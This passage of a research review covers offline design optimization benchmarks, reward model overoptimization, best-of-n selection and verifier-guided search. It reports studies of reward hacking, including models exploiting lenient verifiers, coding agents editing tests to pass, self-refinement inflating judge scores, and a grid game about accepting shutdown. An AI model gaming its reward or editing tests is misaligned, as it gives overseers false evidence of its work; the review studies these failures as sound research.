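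OI compares the average score along the search with the best past design, SI compares that average with the best score the search reached, and SO combines the two. Suppose the best past design scores 1 and four steps give true scores of 1.2, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Then OI is 1.0, SI is 0.63 and SO is 0.77. A search that never moves gets 1.0 on all three.

SO penalizes a collapse that a final "best score found" would hide, but it can't locate a turning point. The four scores above give the same SO in reverse order, when the search starts badly and recovers. The ratios also need positive scores, and the raw scores on the benchmark's spacecraft tasks are negative. On one of these tasks, the best past trajectory scores about −195. A search that held −69 throughout would be far better, yet the formula would give it an OI of only 0.35. The published values for such searches are well above 1, so they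 must be based on rescaled scores, and they depend on the rescaling. A plot of the true score against steps shows any turning point and works with negative scores.

*SOO-Bench* also lets the experimenter choose how poor the data are. It samples designs evenly, ranks them by true score and removes a chosen share from the top and the bottom. In the main tests, Qian, Zhu and colleagues removed a quarter from each end and ran each method for 150 steps. The method CbAS exactly matched the best past score on all four unconstrained spacecraft tasks, which gave it a stability score of 1.00. Another method, CCDDEA, averaged about −59,000 at step 50 on a task where the best past design scored −152. The standard deviation over its eight runs was about 156,000, so one or two very bad runs probably account for most of that average. Some previously stable methods got worse between steps 100 and 150.

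### Where the true scores come from

Every one of these results depends on what the benchmark counts as the true score. *Design-Bench* uses four kinds of source.

| Tasks | Source of the true score |
|---|---|
| DNA sequences of 8 and 10 letters | Laboratory measurements of every possible sequence |
| Ant, D'Kitty and Hopper robots | Physics simulator |
| Neural network architecture | Training the network for 20 epochs and testing it |
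| Superconductor, ChEMBL drug molecules | Random forest, a model trained on measurements |

The 2021 experiments with COMs also used neural networks to supply the true scores for a fluorescent protein and for a stretch of RNA.

Measuring every design works only for small spaces. There are 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, and the past designs include about half of them, so a search can't get very far from its data. This may be why plain ascent did so well there.

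A simulator can score designs in a space too large to measure in full. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues don't expect the best simulated robot to be the best real one. This matters less for testing a search, because the search never queries the simulator and so can't exploit its flaws, and because the simulated score is the true score in the simulated world.

A trained model is a weaker ground truth. The superconductor task's random forest ranks held-out materials well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but those are real materials, and ascent proposes compositions unlike any of them. A random forest predicts by averaging measurements from its training data, so it gives even a nonsensical composition a temperature within the range of real superconductors. Its scores could therefore understate the harm a search does, but forest scores can still show some of it. On the ChEMBL task, which also uses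 a forest, plain ascent lowered the best score from 0.61 to 0.31.

Another mismatch in these tasks is that the search learns from real measurements but is graded by the forest, whose predictions differ slightly from those measurements. In the experiments with image flows, one frozen model produced both the pictures and the correct answers. Relabelling the past designs with the forest's predictions would likewise make the forest the source of both the training labels and the grades. Experiments on language models do this with a trained reward model.

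### A truth that can be written down

The Ehrlich functions in *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) score a sequence of letters with a short formula modelled on protein design, so they need neither a laboratory nor a simulator.

Some pairs of neighbouring letters are banned, and a sequence that contains one is infeasible and scores −∞. This stands in for proteins that a cell can't produce. A feasible sequence should contain $c$ motifs, each made of $k$ letters at fixed spacings. For motif $i$, let $h_i$ be the largest share of its letters that appear with the right spacing anywhere in the sequence, rounded down to a multiple of $1/q$. The score is the product

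$$f(x)=h_1\times h_2\times\cdots\times h_c,$$

and its maximum is 1.

Stanton and colleagues give a tiny example with four letters, here called A, B, C and D. One of their sample tables bans A followed by B, B followed by D, and D followed by A. The sequence has eight letters, and the two motifs are an A with a D three places later and a B with a C two places later.

The sequence AACCBBCC has no banned pair. The first A needs a D in position 4 to complete the first motif, but that position holds a C. No other placement does better, so the sequence has half of the first motif. The B in position 5 has a C in position 7, which completes the second motif. The score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Changing position 4 to D gives AACDBBCC, which scores 1. Changing position 2 to B creates the banned pair AB, and the score drops to −∞. If $q$ were 1, half a motif would earn no credit, so the original sequence would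 score 0 and a search could not tell from the score that a single change would solve it.

A perfect sequence always exists. The generator draws all the motif letters as one legal chain, so they can follow one another in order, and any letter can be repeated to fill the gaps. In the example, this gives AAADBBCC. The formula works for sequences of any length, but blind guessing fails on long ones. About a quarter of all eight-letter sequences avoid the banned pairs here, but fewer than one in $10^{21}$ sequences of 256 letters would.

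The difficulty is adjustable too. Stanton and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the best sequences, on sequences of 256 letters. With motifs of eight letters, it did much worse at $q = 4$ than at $q = 8$ and failed completely at $q = 2$, where an improvement can require four specific changes at once.

### Abstraction or simulation

Stanton and colleagues argue that a test problem has to share the features that make the real search hard, but doesn't have to predict anything about a real protein. Here those features are forbidden regions, changes that help only in combination, and many different solutions. Engineers have tested continuous optimizers on invented functions for decades for the same reason. Molecular simulators tend to be slow, often leave it unclear when a problem counts as solved, and can give high scores to designs that nobody wants. An Ehrlich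 function has a known maximum score of 1, so any lower score can be improved.

They also acknowledge that a test function can be too simple. An older one counts a single structural motif, and maximizing that count is much easier than designing a working protein.

Stanton and colleagues leave out measurement noise, competing goals and confounding conditions because, they argue, these don't fundamentally change the search. That is reasonable if the algorithm queries the true function, as theirs did, but noise and confounding are among the reasons a model fitted to past data gives wrong scores. If one laboratory tested most of the good designs and its instrument read high, a model could learn to give high scores to whatever else that laboratory's designs had in common. Data from an Ehrlich function won't contain this kind of confounding unless the experimenter adds it.

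Ehrlich functions already include one trap found in real design problems. Laboratories mostly record sequences that could be made, so the data may contain no banned pairs, and a model fitted to them would then have no examples of the drop to −∞. To measure the effect, an experimenter could label feasible sequences with an Ehrlich function, fit a network to the labels, search for sequences the network scores highly, and record the true score and the share of infeasible sequences at each step. The genetic algorithm experiments don't measure this effect because their search used the true score directly.

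Work on safe exploration suggests that avoiding infeasible designs can improve a search. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) limits how many times more likely an optimized generator can be to produce any given design than a trusted older generator. The method uses the older generator's record to set this limit so that the expected rate of violations stays below a tolerance the user chooses. In tests on biomolecular sequences, a moderate limit improved the optimization because it wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible designs. This setting allows new measurements, unlike offline optimization.

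### When the data are not enough

*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that high average accuracy in a model is not enough to solve the problem. In one, due to Balkanski and Singer, the true functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, with values between 0 and 1. They are easy to minimize with queries, and a model can learn them with a small average error from a moderate number of samples. But no algorithm that has only the samples can guarantee a result much closer to the minimum than 0.5, or half the range. The minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and the samples contain almost no information about that grouping because nearly every design's score can be predicted without it.

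Qian, Wang and colleagues propose a condition that is enough in some cases. The model must be accurate to within a fraction $\beta$ of the true score at every design the search evaluates while climbing the model. They prove guarantees for two kinds of discrete search, and for gradient descent on convex functions if the model's gradients are accurate along the path.

One of the discrete cases is greedy selection, which picks $k$ items one at a time, such as sensor sites chosen to cover as much ground as possible. With exact scores and $k=10$, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 65% of the best possible value. By their formula, errors of up to 1% along the path lower the guarantee to 59%, and errors of up to 10% lower it to 30%. With $k=100$, errors of up to 1% lower it to 31%. These are worst cases, but they show that a longer search needs a more accurate model.

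The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the one-number example, the penalized line predicts 0.45 for a design whose true score is 0.96, but the search using it still ends well. The condition is impossible to check on a real problem, because the path depends on the model and the true scores along it are unknown. On a task with a known truth, checking it takes one evaluation per visited design, and the largest error on the path would be useful to report alongside the usual average error.

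Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that a model needs to rank designs correctly more than it needs to predict their scores. They define the error as the chance that the model ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one, and bound it by the ranking error on the past data plus several other terms. They single out the term that measures how much the past designs differ from the nearly optimal ones. They conclude that training on rankings is better than training on scores, but their argument compares two upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. Even a small ranking error can ruin a search, as one exploit in a hundred did for best-of-n sampling.

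Lyu and colleagues also find that when the nearly optimal designs lie far enough from the data, some error remains whatever the training method, and no offline search can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. *SOO-Bench* lets researchers approach this situation gradually by removing more and more of the best past designs from the data. When Qian, Zhu and colleagues did so, a standard Bayesian optimizer became steadily less stable. ARCOO, a method that takes smaller steps where a learned energy signals risk, stayed roughly as stable as before.

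## What do planted reward models show about language models?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used one large trained model both to produce the training labels and to grade a language model's answers, which avoids the mismatch in the superconductor task.

### A reward model in place of people

Developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Checking whether optimization against such a model has gone too far would take many more human judgments, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called it the gold reward model.

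A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. The gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 such comparisons and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized the language model's answers against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score, which the optimizer never used.

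They tried two optimizers: best-of-n, which leaves the language model's weights fixed, and reinforcement learning, which changes them so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts in one pass, so only the best-of-n results are directly relevant to iterative inference.

### Two formulas and a peak

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized answers and the starting distribution. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues set the divergence equal to its upper bound, $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The gold score then followed

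$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The score is measured in standard deviations above the starting average. The fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two optimizers and between proxies. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where the gold score is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. (The paper labels a plot of maximum gold scores with $\alpha/2\beta$, which is the location of the peak, not its height.) With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d=2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 candidates. It falls to 0.66 at 60,000 candidates and returns to zero at about 24 million.

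| β (with α = 1) | KL at the peak | Candidates at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 nats | 147 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 6.25 nats | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 0.125 | 16 nats | 24 million | 2.00 |

The number of candidates grows exponentially with the divergence, so cutting $\beta$ by a fifth makes the best $n$ almost ten times larger. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so the formula can't be right for very small $d$.

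Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In best-of-n, though, every candidate comes from the same language model that wrote the training pairs, so the unfamiliar answers must be so rare that the training pairs contain few like them, as in the exactly solvable cases of Khalaf and colleagues and of Halder and Pehlevan, where selection among fixed candidates alone produces a peak.

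### What moved the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined more slowly and peaked higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size performed close to chance, which is a validation loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data made little difference. The loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, compared with 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 different comparisons.

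A larger language model gained less from optimization because its answers started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, which fits Wahi's examples where KL divergence is a poor guide to harm. Penalizing the divergence during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early and did not improve the best trade-off between divergence and gold score.

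Results on single questions are more erratic than these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 to 1,000 candidates, the winner was an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34. At 30,000 candidates, it was an answer about potholes, which scored 0.55, so the gold model rated a wrong answer above the right one. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from another model, and Gao and colleagues warn that the results could transfer poorly to human preferences if both models make the same errors.

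### The same design with newer models

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3-era models, so their fitted constants are mainly of historical interest. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

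This peak score grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. By that law, going from 300,000 to 150 million comparisons would raise the score only about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 300,000, although both are 500-fold increases.

They derive the law from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the rest. A selector can at best find the top answer among the roughly $2pM$ relevant ones, so its gain can't exceed about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. A limit of $K$ on the KL divergence caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the lower of the two caps applies. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence limit should grow with $\log(pM)$.

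This theory explains a ceiling on the gold score but not a decline in it. The proof that a policy can come close to the ceiling uses a proxy equal to the expected gold score given the data, and more optimization against such a proxy never lowers the expected gold score. A trained network can give an extreme, wrong score where that ideal proxy would give one near the average.

The experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), and with noisy labels $\log M$ fitted slightly better. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. Much of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores of the test prompts to find the best n, so their peaks are what a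 user could get with a perfect stopping rule.

### Several proxies at once

If one proxy gives a high score by mistake, another may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

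Suppose the five proxies score a sound answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and a flawed answer 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 3.3. The flawed answer has the higher mean (1.3 vs. 1.0), but the sound answer has the higher minimum (0.9 vs. 0.7) and the higher mean minus half the variance (1.0 vs. 0.8).

In one version of the experiment, Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the gold labels to imitate disagreement among people. With up to 12,500 candidates, the two cautious rules showed no decline in gold score, with or without flipped labels. The mean declined when labels were flipped. At 12,500 candidates, the ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than single proxies when the labels were clean and up to about 75% higher when some were flipped. The comparison uses each method's final score, so some of that advantage might disappear if the single proxies were stopped at their peaks.

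The five proxies were trained on the same data from the same pretrained starting point, so they could make the same errors, which none of these rules would detect. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites a later 2023 result that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In Coste and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the cautious rules reduced the decline but prevented it only with a small KL penalty.

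*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also favours caution, based on a training experiment with permit-or-forbid rules, where a program can compute the correct answers exactly. Models learned to exploit verifiers that were too lenient, while verifiers that were too strict only weakened the training signal.

### Retraining the proxy

Another remedy, similar to the training of conservative objective models, is to collect new labels on the answers that optimization finds. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues predicted that this raises the final gold score by $\beta d\log k$ if $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance $d$ and the constants stay the same. The second round then adds $0.69\beta d$, the third $0.41\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\beta d$.

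Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each, the latest language model wrote new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a gold model labelled them, and a new proxy learned from the labels before reinforcement learning began again. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence exceeded roughly 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

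The best results came from training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original weights. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's weights, the model could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the last two rounds. Continuing from the previous weights is closer to the procedure that Gao and colleagues' formula describes, but the formula assumes many short rounds, and here the early rounds ran past their peaks. So although the diminishing returns agree with the prediction, the experiment is not a fair test of it. Wolf and colleagues did not test whether the retrained proxies would make best-of-n safer.

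### Answers that need no gold model

Answers to mathematics problems with known solutions can be checked without a second model. Yano and colleagues used 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model, and scored them with reward models that ranked highly on a recent benchmark. As n grew, the chance that n answers included a correct one rose quickly, but the accuracy of the reward model's pick often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. In most settings, correct answers scored higher on average but the scores of wrong answers varied more, which in their theory is the condition for accuracy to fall when n is large.

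They also propose a stopping rule that needs no correct answers. After each new candidate, the rule fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. It stops if the other distribution has the larger spread and the estimated crossover point has passed, but never before 32 candidates. With a reward model that was especially prone to decline, the rule improved accuracy on the problem sets where decline occurred and reduced computation. Where accuracy kept rising, stopping early brought no improvement. The rule would also mislabel the two groups on a problem where wrong answers score higher on average.

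### Search that prunes too much

A verifier, a model that scores full or partial solutions, can also guide the writing of a solution. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied beam search in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. At each step, the language model writes several continuations, the verifier scores all the partial solutions, and the search keeps only the best $b$. One of their verifiers estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether its steps were correct. They compared the $b$ solutions from beam search with $b$ solutions written independently, and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution.

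On GSM8K, the step-judging verifier gave search a lead of more than 20 percentage points over independent sampling at one solution. By 16 solutions search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about five points, even though it generated about eight continuations at each step for every one it kept. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, search fell further behind. The figures below show the coverage of search minus that of independent sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points.

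| Verifier | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Chance of success | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Correct steps | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Correct steps | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

When Yu and colleagues left Level 5 out of the training data, the success-predicting verifier's deficit on Level 5 grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

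Independent sampling can overtake search as the number of attempts grows. Suppose an independent attempt succeeds 10% of the time, while the verifier guides search correctly on 60% of problems and discards every promising path on the rest. Search then has 60% coverage however many solutions it generates. Independent sampling has 10% coverage with one attempt, 57% with eight and 97% with 32. Real search does better than this as it keeps more paths, but its coverage grows too slowly to keep the lead.

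In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by the success-predicting verifier, the language model wrote partial solutions that could still have succeeded, but at some step the verifier discarded all of them. Randomly choosing which partial solutions to keep, with better odds for higher scores, preserved a promising one up to about 12 percentage points more often.

Although search fell behind, its coverage still rose with more solutions. But when Yu and colleagues kept eight solutions and generated more continuations at each step, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. With more continuations, the verifier had more chances to overrate a bad path, as in best-of-n.

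Later papers reach similar conclusions. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyzes search that keeps a single path, where one verifier error can ruin the solution. Keeping more paths reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the search can still fail if enough errors coincide. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that extra computation can lower accuracy when search aggressively maximizes noisy verifier scores, and that sampling-based methods are more stable.

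### Checking each answer fifty times

In the same month as Yu and colleagues' study, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* that accuracy kept rising. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, wrote 200 complete solutions to each problem, then checked each one up to 50 times by rewriting it as a formal proof and looking for errors. The solution that passed the largest share of checks was selected, and direct comparisons settled close calls.

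| Problems solved | AIME 2024 | MATH | LiveBench Math | LiveBench Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 of 15 | 426 of 500 | 104 of 200 | 63 of 140 |
| Most common of 200 answers | 4 of 15 | 460 of 500 | 118 of 200 | 75 of 140 |
| Best-checked of 200 solutions | 8 of 15 | 467 of 500 | 135 of 200 | 97 of 140 |
| At least one of 200 correct | 11 of 15 | 495 of 500 | 164 of 200 | 137 of 140 |

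The largest gains came from increasing the number of solutions and the number of checks together. On one AIME problem, only one of 200 solutions was right, and 124 gave the same wrong answer. The right solution passed 98% of its checks, while the strongest wrong answer, which 11 solutions gave, passed 76%.

This problem shows why each candidate needs more checks when there are more candidates. Suppose for simplicity that all 11 of those wrong solutions pass each check with probability 0.76. With five checks each, the chance that at least one passes all five is 96%. With 50 checks each, the chance that at least one passes 49 or more is about one in 5,000. But repeated checks can't help if the model consistently accepts a false proof.

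Zhao and colleagues also found that selection became more accurate as the pool grew, even when counting only problems where the pool contained a correct solution. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is carefully argued and so easier to confirm. In Yano and colleagues' terms, the best correct solutions improved more than the best wrong ones.

Checking did not help on LiveBench's olympiad tasks, where it solved 10 of 44 problems and choosing the most common answer solved 11. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the unusual format of the questions. The full procedure cost about $650 per AIME problem at the time, and discarding weak solutions early could cut that to about $200. The main results come from single runs, and a pool of 200 solutions is too small to rule out a decline with larger pools.

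### Why the two results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from different measures of success. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, counting a problem as solved if any of the solutions was correct, while Zhao and colleagues counted only the one solution they selected. Zhao and colleagues sampled their solutions independently, so their method would have exactly the same coverage as repeated sampling, which is given in the last row of the table. Checking the solutions can't raise coverage, but it picks out a correct solution for some of the covered problems, which gives the user a single answer to act on.

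The verifier in beam search also judged partial solutions, while Zhao and colleagues checked finished ones. Beam search can't recover a path once it is discarded, so the risk of losing a good path grows with the length of the solution. If the verifier keeps a promising path 97% of the time at each of ten steps, it keeps one to the end only 74% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' method, an error in checking one solution did not prevent the model from writing another.

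Choosing between partial solutions can still work. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose an agent's next action at each turn, and the agent passed the tests on more tasks. A judge found cheating, such as editing the tests, in 17 of 2,300 passing attempts, and no more often with selection than without it.

The verifiers also differed in strength. Yu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models that scored each partial solution once, however many candidates there were. Zhao and colleagues used a much larger model and many checks. Neither study varied the measure, the timing and the strength of the verifier separately. Running the repeated checks inside a beam search and reporting both coverage and the accuracy of one selected answer would show how much each contributes.

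## How far do results from synthetic tasks carry over?

The main objection to synthetic tasks is that a problem simple enough to solve exactly may lack the errors that matter. For example, a reward model can overrate an essay for its length or confident tone, and a sudoku has no equivalent of either. The usual reply is that a method shouldn't be trusted on problems with unknown answers if it fails when the answers are known.

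Failure on a synthetic task justifies rejecting a method, provided that the cause of the failure could also occur in real use, but a pass gives a method much less support. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on small grid games in which the model sees one reward and the experimenter records a different, hidden one. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned roughly the maximum hidden reward. Its written reasoning showed that it had walked into the shutdown tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect, so a model that understood the tile might behave quite differently.

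### Errors and optimizers

A result transfers only if the proxy's errors relate to true quality in the synthetic task as they do in real use. If errors are independent of true quality and very large ones are rare enough, more optimization keeps helping, as in Gui and colleagues' case of normal errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found little sign of very large errors in two open reward models, so independent errors would not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that real errors are not independent, because the features that push a score too high may also make the answer worse.

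One of their examples shows how little dependence this takes. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals true quality, except that it adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 when true quality is between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose a selector accepts only answers whose proxy score reaches some minimum.

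| Minimum proxy score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality, errors on middling answers only | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Average true quality, the same errors on all answers | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

In the first row, quality peaks and then falls because nearly all the highest scores come from middling answers with large errors. (The paper gives the limit for very high scores as 0, but it is actually 1, because the best of the middling answers need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score.) An experimenter who makes a proxy by adding independent normal noise to the true score will therefore tend to get results that are too favourable. Planting exploits among the top answers can make results too unfavourable, because it guarantees a decline. Only six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model that Gui and colleagues examined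 had misleading top scores.

The optimizer used in the synthetic task also has to match the one used in the real task. A short search misses rare errors, so a small task usually makes a proxy look safer than it is. As Wahi points out, what a method could produce in principle differs from what a particular search finds, so a proxy that holds up under one search may fail under another.

Using a more capable model can have the opposite effect to searching for longer. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents one set of tests to work with and kept another set hidden. Strong and weak models alike passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, though none closed it. A synthetic task that uses a weak model may therefore overstate how much exploitation a better one would show. Capability does not always help, however. When Çağatan and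 Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened at every size.

### Dimension

Errors that a search finds in a task with many dimensions may not appear in a version with few. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, one network made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search that used gradient steps along the sphere to raise the network's loss still found misclassified points, on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. In 90 or fewer dimensions, the same search found no errors.

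They also proved a limit that holds for any classifier. If it is correct on a share $p$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. With 99% accuracy, the limit is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. Refinement on a learned score is also a directed search, so success in ten dimensions is weak evidence about thousands.

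Researchers had already found that accurate networks have errors close to ordinary inputs on real images, as they do on the spheres. The geometric explanation carried over less well. On handwritten digits, which vary mostly along a few directions rather than equally in all directions like the spheres, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that covered 1% of images and lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry alone does not explain why they were so close. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) concluded that this kind of geometry is not the only reason for such errors in image classifiers. Using tighter estimates, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that it should not count as the main cause on the image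 benchmarks tested.

### The mix of problems

Researchers usually test a purpose-built network on problems from the same generator as its training data, so its results overstate how well it would do on other kinds of problems. A general-purpose language model may instead do worse on an invented task than on ordinary questions, because the format is unfamiliar.

How much a mismatch between synthetic and real data matters depends on the decision being made. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared real and synthetic drone images as tests for choosing a vision model. The same model scored best on synthetic images of road debris as on real ones, although the scores shifted systematically and the order of the lower-ranked models was uncertain. All five synthetic collections in the study had too few of the smallest targets, so they could easily mislead someone choosing a model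 to detect small objects.

Training on synthetic tasks can also transfer. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) trained an image generator on scenes of coloured shapes, where a program can check the result. On 160 natural prompts, people preferred its images to those from the generator before this training 71.6% of the time. Compared with a generator trained on prompts that name real objects, it was better at placing and counting objects, which it had learned from the shapes, and about equal at drawing single objects.

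### Essays that people judged

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used human judgment as the ground truth. The study began with 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a language model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy, the author, rewrote it. Three people then scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody scored two versions from the same series of rewrites.

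With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For the development of ideas, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or eventually fell.

Pan and colleagues varied whether each copy could see one or three earlier rounds. The gap appeared when author and judge saw the same number of rounds, and was larger with three than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, but 23 essays per setting could easily be too few to detect a modest one. GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and the scores humans gave its essays were rising again by the later rounds.

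They suggest that author and judge miss the same flaws, so the author drifts toward essays that both overrate. In one of their controls, another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. This does not fit their explanation well, because that copy should also have overrated the essays if they exploited a flaw in the model itself. The inflated scores seem to depend on the judge seeing the conversation, perhaps because having just requested changes biases it toward rating the next version as better.

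In most synthetic tasks, the proxy depends only on the problem and the answer, so this error could not arise, which supports the objection. But once researchers know about such an error, they can build it into a task, for instance by having a language model judge sudoku boards while it can see its own earlier comments.

### Exact posteriors and language models

In the wind tunnels of Agarwal and colleagues, the kind of rule was known in advance. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made that unknown too. In its main task, a coin toss decides between two classes of rule for 16 symbols. The first class contains every one-to-one rule, and the second contains only those that swap symbols in pairs, so that if 3 maps to 9, then 9 maps to 3. A random rule from the chosen class then produces the data.

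Counting the rules that fit the data gives the exact posterior over the two classes. After two observations that don't test a swap, the probability of the swapping class rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. If the third observation completes a swap, that probability jumps to 0.95, because a random one-to-one rule would complete the swap only one time in 14.

A transformer with 2.8 million parameters trained on this task matched the entropy of the exact predictions to within about 0.01 bits and the probability of the swapping class to within 0.004. Dalal and colleagues also tested arithmetic rules in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The table gives the average error in entropy.

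| Special class of rules | Symbols keep their meaning | New meanings in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |
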